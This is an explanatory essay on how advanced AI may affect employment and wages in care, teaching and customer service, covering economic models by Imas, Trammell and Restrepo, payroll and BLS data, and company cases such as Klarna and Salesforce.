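Imas thinks much of the money will go to the relational sector, where buyers value the human involvement itself. He is a professor at the University of Chicago and also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, so he works for a company that gains if people believe him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work people do.)

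His argument extends the income effect. As AI makes commodities cheap and people richer, he expects them to spend a growing share of their money on the relational sector, because some of the desire for what it sells is comparative. The philosopher René Girard held that people want things partly because others want them. A man who owns enough coats to keep warm may still buy an Armani suit, partly because other people recognize it and want one too. That sort of desire is hard to satisfy completely.

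*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about status and proof of human origin, and adds that mentoring and teaching may keep a premium because people enjoy helping others learn. This could keep many people teaching, but it might not pay them well, since people often accept lower pay for work they enjoy.

Imas is optimistic, but he claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He accepts that the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay, may shrink as automation advances, though it has been roughly 60% for a long time. He also limits the argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on making commodities for richer ones could lose their customers before they can afford a relational sector of their own.

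He points out that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, a little under a third of all workers. That number includes hospital billing clerks and hotel cleaners, and most of the rest have jobs because no machine could do the work. No one knows how many of these jobs would survive only because customers prefer a human. If AI took every job outside these services, these services would have to more than triple in size to employ everyone.

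#### Hubmer's evidence on households

The best support for Imas's view of spending comes from Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*. Hubmer worked out how much of each dollar a household spends ends up as somebody's pay, counting the whole supply chain. Suppose 70 cents of every dollar spent on tuition goes to workers, and 30 cents of every dollar spent on electricity. A household that splits its money evenly between the two supports 50 cents of pay per dollar. (These figures are an illustration.)

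Using spending records from 91,894 American households between 1980 and 2015, Hubmer found that the labor content of spending was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th. If people keep the same tastes as they get richer, economic growth should therefore raise the labor share.

*The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* suggests that rising incomes shift work towards both high-skilled and low-skilled workers, because the sectors that richer households favour employ many of both, as a hospital employs surgeons and cleaners. It estimates that rising and more unequal incomes account for about a quarter of the growth in high-skilled workers' share of hours between 1980 and 2016, and about half of the growth in low-skilled workers' share.

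But the labor share still fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007, and it fell most in goods that take a lot of equipment to make. Hubmer estimates that until the early 1980s the income effect roughly cancelled out the replacement of workers by machines. Then equipment prices began falling by roughly 6% a year instead of 3%, and companies replaced workers faster than richer households' spending could make up for. Hubmer reached the same conclusion in the published version (2023).

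This supports Imas's narrower claim but also limits it. Growth shifts spending toward work that people do, but cheaper machines can have a stronger opposite effect, and AI could make machines cheaper much faster than computers did. Jobs and the labor share can also move separately. According to econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the US labor share has been falling through a period of low unemployment.

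### Trammell and the singers of Mongolia

Trammell makes the fullest case against relying on human-made goods, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with the strongest version of the view he rejects. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of goods that need a human by definition, such as a live concert. Machines can give this person up to 10 points of satisfaction and humans at most 1, so the taste for human work is mild. Now let the machine-made goods multiply while each person still gets one unit of human work. If prices follow what one more unit is worth to buyers, spending divides like this:

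| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

When there are 10 units of a machine-made good, one more adds almost nothing to anyone's life, so the price has fallen much faster than the quantity has grown. Trammell notes that standard growth models leave out this possibility because they treat everything the economy makes as a single output.

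He still doesn't expect it to happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their money on singers. After a thousand years of growth, the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero. Cars and smartphones offered things that no number of horses could. In the formula, inventions keep raising the 10, and advanced AI could invent new products as well as manufacture them.

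Trammell uses Coca-Cola as an example of a product with a strong identity. Its maker can hold supply at the most profitable level, which puts it in a stronger position than workers, who can't collectively ration their labor. Yet the original Coke fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, as other companies developed drinks that people liked about as much.

He gives several further reasons to doubt that human work will dominate spending.

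- **Time.** An hour with a human performer is an hour not spent on something else. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi, and Trammell thinks rich people who do would refuse a human driver even for free. As machine-made experiences improve, giving up an hour of them costs more.
- **Other scarce things.** Natural beaches, historical artifacts and newly patented products are scarce too, and could absorb the money instead. Mining alone is 1.2% of the American economy, against 1.1% for all arts, entertainment and recreation.
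- **Contests.** Companies and governments may keep spending on lawyers, marketing, hacking and weapons, because what matters is having more than a rival. If AI does this work, the money goes to the owners of machines.
- **People who would rather invest.** Some very rich people want to build or own more and don't much want to consume. They save the most, so over time they hold more of the wealth. Once machines can build machines, their investments need no workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a similar shift of savings toward automated labor.

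The point about time matters for therapy and tutoring, where a large part of what the client gives up is their own time. It matters little for a frail man who needs help getting out of the bath, because he has to spend that time whoever helps him.

#### Imas's answer

Imas replies that singers are the wrong example, because his relational sector consists mostly of education, care, therapy and hospitality. He also argues that craftsmen declined because factory shirts replaced handmade ones when most people were too poor to pay extra. Once commodities are cheap enough, he expects spending to turn back toward things made or provided by people. He cites today's billionaires, who already have every machine-made good they could want and still buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food.

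Trammell answered him in a comment on the essay, arguing that billionaires can't show what future households would buy, because many of those things don't exist yet. At any given time, Trammell wrote, the rich spend more than the poor on the human touch, and this has probably been true since the Dark Ages. But a medieval English lord with forty times the average income would be a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 a year spends money in 2026, because many of the things the American buys did not exist then.

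Trammell seems right about the billionaires, and Imas about the singers. Spending on health care and education has grown enormously despite all the inventions, unlike spending on songs. But that growth happened while machines could not nurse or teach. Trammell lists nursing, teaching and haircuts as the main exceptions to the rule that people find substitutes, and attributes them to the large lead that human minds and hands had over anything else. If that lead disappears, these jobs will depend on how much extra people will pay for a human nurse or teacher, which nobody has measured.

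### Restrepo's economy where machines can do everything

Restrepo models how an economy would divide up the work if machines could do all of it at some price. His model doesn't depend on knowing people's tastes in such detail. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and, like Imas, has a connection to an AI company. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that he had joined its Economic Advisory Council (Anthropic 2025), which he discloses in the chapter.

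Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and that the supply of compute (computing power) keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. An hour of nursing, for example, might take a certain number of calculations, including those needed to control a robot. That number may be so large that nobody bothers to automate the work, and he assumes that any missing human touch would make it larger.

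He then sorts work into two kinds. For the economy to keep growing, bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable. (The term is unrelated to Frey and Osborne's engineering bottlenecks.) His examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics and national security. The amount of supplementary work can stay the same while the economy grows, without its price rising forever. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges, and perhaps academic economics.

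Restrepo doesn't put nursing, teaching or therapy on either list. In the earlier example of 100 workers, care behaved like bottleneck work, since its price rose tenfold when the supply of goods grew.

#### Ten people and a growing supply of compute

To illustrate the model, suppose ten people consume only food and care, and want one unit of care with every unit of food. One unit of each makes a bundle. Each person can produce one unit of either in a week. A machine uses 1 unit of compute to produce a unit of food and 100 to produce a unit of care.

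| | No machines | 10,000 units of compute | 1,000,000 units of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundles produced each week | 5 | 109 | 9,911 |
| Care given by people | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Care given by machines | 0 | 99 | 9,901 |
| Weekly wage, in bundles | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Labor share | 100% | 9% | 0.1% |

Without machines, five people produce food and five give care. Once machines arrive, all ten people move to care, because machines are relatively worse at it. But ten units of care can go with only ten units of food, so if all 10,000 units of compute went into food, 9,990 units of food would have no matching care. Moving compute into care is therefore worthwhile, even though a unit of care takes a hundred times as much compute as a unit of food, and machines end up giving about nine tenths of the care.

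In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using compute instead, however much compute that took.

#### Comparative advantage

Many economists expect people to keep their jobs because of Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries both gain from trade if each makes the goods it gives up the least to produce, even if one of them is better at making everything. By the same reasoning, people should have useful work even if AI is better at every task.

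The principle holds in the example. A machine has to give up 100 units of food to provide one unit of care, while a person gives up only one, so all ten people specialise in care and nobody is unemployed. But comparative advantage doesn't keep machines from doing the same work. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's original case requires only one of the two countries to specialise. If one country is very large, it makes both goods, and its costs set both prices. Amodei has described future AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and in this model AI would be the very large country.

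The comparative advantage argument also leaves out what it costs a company to fit people into a process built for machines. Patel suggested that AI systems might work thousands of times faster than people, so a company might not want a human in the process even at a low wage. Trammell compared this to the O-ring model in reverse, with the human's slower or less reliable work lowering the quality of the whole product. Jobs that involve helping people are probably less vulnerable to this problem, because the patient or pupil sets the pace.

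#### The cap on wages

In the example, a week of human care saves 100 units of compute. Producing a bundle takes 101 units, so an employer would pay at most 0.99 bundles for that week. When the supply of compute grows a hundredfold, the wage stays at 0.99 bundles. Restrepo finds the same for any mix of bottleneck work. Wages settle at the value of the compute that would replace the worker, and all further growth goes to whoever owns the compute.

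Supplementary work can be left entirely to people, but its wages are below this cap because it would otherwise be profitable to automate. Restrepo imagines a society that uses its compute for fusion energy and defence against asteroids and leaves large parts of today's labor market unchanged. This is good news for anyone who worries only about the number of jobs. However, Restrepo writes that supplementary work "may offer continuity but not rising wages."

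How people would reach that point depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, companies automate tasks gradually and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful but AI still lacks some abilities, wages can jump or fall suddenly with each advance. Workers may earn a large premium for the last task in their job that machines can't do, then lose it once machines can. Radiologists would be an obvious example.

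### How small the labor share could become

Restrepo's cap on wages also limits the labor share. The upper limit is the compute needed to replace all human workers, divided by the sum of that compute and all the compute that machines have. In the example where machines have 10,000 units and replacing all workers would take 1,000, the limit is 1,000 / 11,000, or about 9%.

For the real world, he uses estimates that a human brain does between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. Take the lower figure and 8 billion people. Together they equal 8 × 10^25 operations a second. If machines reached 10^28, the labor share would be at most

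8 × 10^25 / (10^28 + 8 × 10^25) = 0.8%

compared with roughly 60% now.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. With 10^18 operations per brain, the limit is 44%, and machines would need to reach 10^30 to bring it below 1%. Restrepo's somewhat dated estimate of the world's current computing capacity is 10^21, which equals only 100,000 brains even at the lower figure per brain, so the limit has no effect today. Reaching 10^28 would take ten million times as much, or about 23 doublings. Restrepo also cites a very long-run estimate of 10^54, at which the labor share would be practically zero on any assumption about the brain. The brain figures are only a stand-in, since an AI might need much more or much less compute than a brain to do a nurse's job.

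Pay doesn't have to be low even if workers receive only a tiny share of national income. If the economy grew to 100 times its present size, 0.8% of it would equal 80% of today's national income, which is more than all workers combined earn now.

### Why wages could be higher than today's

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone where nobody used AI and produced everything the old way, they would earn what they did before. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, the economy would produce more by moving them into the zone, and a competitive market would already have done so. In the small example, the ten people could ignore the machines and make half a bundle each, so they would not work for less than that, and they get nearly twice as much.

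The argument is about the total, so individual workers can still lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy, and if data centers and automated farms outbid them, they could not go back to the old way of living. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. He adds that even if wages fell, the combined income from labor, land and other scarce resources would rise, though a home aide whose wages fell would benefit only if she owned some of the land or other resources.

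### Objections to Restrepo's model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to the chapter in *Discussion*, doubt that every kind of work has a compute equivalent. They argue that compute couldn't replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle and achievement. The same might be true of therapists whose clients want another person to know what happened to them. But *Discussion* also shows that an economy can still grow without limit if it automates enough tasks and leaves the rest to people, so athletes could keep their jobs while their share of the economy shrank toward zero.

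Whether that happens depends on how much people want human work as they get richer, and Imas and Restrepo disagree about this. If people value a human carer more and more as everything else becomes plentiful, and no amount of compute can substitute for one, carers' wages can rise without limit, as Baumol's example suggests. If enough compute can substitute for a human carer, wages stop rising at the cap.

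Thompson and colleagues also object to Restrepo's assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both people and compute exactly doubles output. Rare earth minerals might run short, which would limit output. The assumption also implies that people divide their spending in the same way however rich they get. Lashkari and other researchers found in data from 39 countries that they don't. Allowing for this would make care a larger part of the economy, but it would help human carers only if people preferred them to machines.

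They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does. His proof compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose in the move to full automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job, as happened to inventory clerks.

Their last doubt is about the supply of compute. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite a computer vision study estimating that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Slower progress in chips might therefore delay Restrepo's economy without preventing it.

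#### Who would have the money to pay for help

In Restrepo's model, most income goes to the owners of compute. He suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. The model also assumes that workers earn the full value of what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that this might stop being true if AI companies' shareholders became rich enough to gain overwhelming political power, and that people might then need redistribution to maintain their welfare.

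Who owns the machines would also affect how many helping jobs there are. If one household in a hundred owned all the machines and the other 99 depended on working for it, there would be too few jobs, because no family needs that many nurses, tutors and therapists. If every household received a share of the income from the machines, they could pay one another for help, such as companionship for a widower.

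## What has happened to these jobs since 2019

Broady and colleagues at the Chicago Fed compared Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of each occupation's probability of automation with the change in its employment from 2019 to 2024. On average, high-risk occupations lost 3% of their workers and medium-risk occupations lost 6%, while low-risk occupations gained 8%.

The forecast was right about which group would do best, but it was a poor guide to single occupations. These are some of the jobs in the study that involve dealing with one person at a time:

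| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Microsoft AI score | Change in jobs, 2019–24 | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 40% | −51% | +22% |
| Massage therapists | 54% | 1% | −10% | +34% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 49% | −9% | +14% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | 44% | −7% | +22% |
| Emergency call handlers | 49% | 35% | +6% | +24% |
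| Oral surgeons | 0.4% | 3% | +15% | +52% |
| Farm and home management educators | 0.8% | 41% | +18% | +15% |
| Personal financial advisers | 58% | 35% | +29% | +34% |

Frey and Osborne gave massage therapists, customer service agents and financial advisers almost the same probability of automation, yet the number of massage therapists and customer service agents fell while the number of financial advisers grew by more than a quarter. The Microsoft score would not have predicted this either, because AI can do almost none of a massage therapist's work and a good deal of a financial adviser's.

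### What the comparison leaves out

The study can't show whether the helping professions are safe, because it leaves out most of them, including nurses, schoolteachers, social workers and counsellors. Microsoft's researchers had listed the 40 occupations with the highest AI scores and the 40 with the lowest, and Broady and colleagues could match 70 of these to the 2013 forecast. These are not the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne labelled by hand.

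The averages also count every occupation equally, however few people work in it. Employment of fashion and artists' models rose by 131%. Without that small occupation, the average for high-risk jobs fell by about 6%, the same as for medium-risk jobs. Without prosthodontists, the dentists who replace missing teeth, the average for low-risk jobs grew by 5% instead of 8%.

The pandemic makes it hard to judge AI's effect by comparing 2019 with 2024. In 2020 the jobs with the lowest Microsoft scores lost 9.5% of their workers, probably because so few of them could work from home, while the jobs with the highest scores lost only 4.2%. By 2024 the low-scoring jobs were still 1.3% below their 2019 level and the high-scoring ones were 4% above it. This difference is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than halfway through the period, and the pattern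 reversed in the final year. Employment in the high-scoring jobs fell from 8.66 million to 8.62 million that year, while employment in the low-scoring jobs grew by 2.4%.

### Customer service since ChatGPT

Among workers who help people, forecasters most often expected AI to replace customer service agents, and their numbers have begun to fall faster. The occupation lost 7% of its workers in the five years to 2024, or about 1.4% a year. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* reports that it lost another 4.8%, or 130,180 people, in the year to May 2025, based on figures BLS released in May 2026. BLS builds each estimate from three years of surveys, so comparisons between single years are rough, but a threefold increase in the rate of decline is hard to dismiss.

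AI is probably not the only cause. Companies have also moved call centres abroad and let customers track parcels or claim refunds online without calling, much as smartphones let people bank without visiting a branch.

BLS had also listed 18 occupations that it thought AI would affect, including customer service agents, paralegals, interpreters and several kinds of secretary. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% in the same year, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The number of medical secretaries grew, but employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6%.

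### Companies that replaced service staff

Company announcements are more dramatic than the national figures, and some companies have gone back on theirs. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, though, and later that year said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

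In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call centre jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised and told the 45 workers they could stay.

The business software company Salesforce has reported the largest cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it reduce its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells those agents to other companies, so it had a reason to emphasize the figure. It also said it had moved hundreds of the affected staff to other jobs.

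The reasons for the reversals matter more than their number. The Australian bank misjudged how much work its bot was doing. Klarna complained mostly about quality, which supports premise 2 (machines do this work badly) only while the quality stays low. Klarna also wanted to keep a human within reach, which is closer to premise 3, but that takes far fewer than 700 people.

Unexplained layoffs are harder to use as evidence. Broady and colleagues mention that the clothing retailer H&M announced 181 layoffs at a Chicago call centre in February 2026 without saying whether AI had anything to do with them. Call centres also lose staff constantly, so many companies can shrink them without layoffs by not replacing those who leave, as AT&T did with many of its operators.

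### Young workers in exposed jobs

If employers are adjusting in this way, the effect should appear first among people looking for a first job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tests this using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by the 2023 exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

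Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 15% when they made the same calculation with data to July 2025.

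Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose by about 4%. Young workers were no more likely to lose a job in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but employers were hiring fewer of them.

The type of AI use also mattered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people hand tasks over to Claude (automation) from those in which Claude assists them (augmentation), the same distinction as in the social worker's week. In payroll data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation higher an occupation scored on automation. There was no such fall where Claude mostly assisted, and workers over 40 in those jobs did slightly better than others.

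Base salaries hardly changed, and their trends were similar in exposed and less exposed jobs. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and commission, however.

#### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. One reason for caution is that exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic and then fell back. Relative to the least exposed jobs, they fell about 30 percentage points from their 2020 peak. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic level, so the boom can't explain the whole drop.

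The second fact is that exposed jobs mostly go to graduates. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI, such as what they missed in school during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure could be too low, because AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, so part of its effect may look like an effect of education.

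Other researchers have found a similar pattern with other data. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study, found that AI exposure is associated with falling employment only among younger workers. Unemployment has also risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, shows that this is because people are taking longer to find their next job, not because they are losing jobs at a higher rate.

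Economists disagree about AI's effect on recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates in the most exposed fields and that their earnings fell by 13%. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Both findings could be partly right. A law graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, and the Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. Some telephone operators also moved to lower-paying work after the switch to dialling.

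Even if AI explains the whole gap among the young, it doesn't explain all of the weakness in the wider job market. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, calculate that workers in less exposed jobs account for about half of the fall in the job-finding rate among unemployed people since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

### Why the Yale tracker finds nothing

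The Budget Lab at Yale measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing. If 10 of every 100 workers are secretaries and 5 are aides, and three years later 8 are secretaries and 7 are aides, then in effect 2 in 100 workers have switched occupations. The reasoning, explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, is that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs most at risk.

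The Budget Lab's first results, published in October 2025, showed no discernible disruption in the 33 months after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). Its update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

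This contradicts the payroll study less than it seems to, because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among that 57% comes to about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which would barely change the mix of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves find no widespread job losses.

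The data also differ. The Budget Lab relies on the government's monthly household survey, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that this survey is much smaller than ADP's records. Once researchers divide its respondents by narrow age group and by exposure, each group has too few people for precise estimates. ADP's sample is large enough, but it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. If young people are finding work at new companies instead, the sample would miss it.

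Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested their results against a larger Census Bureau survey. This table shows how much faster or slower employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, in percentage points:

| Sector | ADP payrolls | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 | −2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
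| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The two sources agree about offices but disagree about the sector that contains most of the helping professions, where the Census survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than those in unexposed ones. About half of that 25-point gap may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, since the gap shrinks by 13 points when researchers simply count the people who answered. Either way, the alarming figures for young workers come mostly from offices, so the 19% is not a reliable guide to schools and hospitals.

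### How much of the growth in care is due to ageing

Care employment has kept growing. Home health and personal care aides were the largest occupation in the United States in May 2024, with four million workers, according to Home Health Line's *Home health aides among largest occupations in the U.S* (2025). Over the following year, jobs in home health care services grew by 3.6%, from 1,734,200 to 1,797,100, more than four times as fast as overall employment. Much besides AI affects these jobs, however, and Home Health Line's monthly figures show that the industry lost about 55,000 of them in April 2025 alone.

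Aides have low exposure to AI, and the population is ageing, so either low exposure or rising demand could explain their growth. Jobs with only one of these advantages can help to separate the two explanations. AI can't give a massage, clean a hotel room or wash a restaurant's dishes, yet between 2019 and 2024 the number of massage therapists fell by 10%, and the numbers of cleaners and dishwashers each fell by 8%. The pandemic probably explains much of the decline, but these jobs had not recovered by 2024 despite their low exposure. Medical secretaries mostly deal with records and appointments, which AI handles well, and BLS had put them on its list of affected jobs. Their number still grew, because the doctors and hospitals they work for had more patients.

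So far, demand has mattered more than exposure to AI. Low exposure doesn't create jobs by itself, but it means that when more old people need help with washing and dressing, someone has to hire a person to do it. The growth in care since 2019 would probably have happened without AI.

Employment in education supports the same conclusion. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of university teachers fell by 6% in economics, 3% in business and 7% in library science, although Frey and Osborne had given all three jobs a 3% probability of automation. Teaching jobs depend on the number of students, which falls as a country ages.

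### What BLS projects for 2035

BLS expects the pattern to continue. It projects 5.9 million more American jobs in 2035 than in 2025, an increase of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. Private health care and social assistance would add over 2.2 million of these, or 37%. Home health and personal care aides alone would add 847,300, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country*, or about one new job in seven. Nurse practitioners would grow faster than any other occupation, by 41%.

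BLS expects the group that includes social workers and counsellors to grow by 7.4%, about twice the average. Education is not among the five fastest-growing groups.

BLS expects office and administrative workers to lose 752,100 jobs over a decade as AI and other automation reduce demand for them. It expects customer service agents to lose 141,800, which is a cautious forecast because the occupation lost nearly as many in the year to May 2025.

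BLS is deliberately cautious. It assumes that productivity will grow as it has in the past, and it adjusts an occupation's forecast only where it sees convincing evidence of a lasting change. It has no data on how much more AI will raise productivity in one industry than in another, so it doesn't try to estimate the difference. BLS warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology changes much faster than it has in the past.

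The total is even weaker evidence about AI than the forecasts for single occupations. BLS first projects how many people will want to work, then assumes that nearly all of them will have jobs, so its model can't produce mass unemployment, whatever AI does. The 5.9 million extra jobs mostly reflect population growth and ageing. They aren't evidence that there will be enough work, because the model assumes there will be.

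### What the growing jobs pay

The occupation that BLS expects to add the most care jobs is one of the worst paid in the country. These are average annual wages in May 2025, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*:

| Occupation | Average annual pay | Compared with the average for all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | $101,420 | 145% |
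| All occupations | $69,770 | 100% |
| Customer service representatives | $46,590 | 67% |
| Stockers and order fillers | $39,540 | 57% |
| Retail salespersons | $37,310 | 53% |
| Home health and personal care aides | $36,120 | 52% |
| Cashiers | $33,180 | 48% |

An aide earns about half the national average and less than someone who stacks shelves. A customer service agent who loses her job to a chatbot and becomes an aide would take a pay cut of about 22%, or more than $10,000 a year. Politicians often recommend this kind of move from a shrinking job to a growing one. Nursing pays more than twice her customer service salary, but she would need years of training.

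Demand for aides has not raised their relative pay much either. They earned 51.5% of the average wage in May 2024 and 51.8% a year later. Government programmes, especially Medicaid, pay for much of this care, so a home care agency can't simply charge more when it runs short of staff.

Pay data are slightly more encouraging for hands-on work in general. Between 2019 and 2024, average pay rose by 25% in the jobs with the lowest Microsoft scores and by 22% in those with the highest, while consumer prices rose by about 23%. Cleaners, massage therapists and dishwashers all got increases of around 35%, even as their numbers fell. Employers may have had to pay more to fill jobs that people had left during the pandemic. Interpreters, whose work can largely be done by software, got 14%, so their pay fell after inflation.
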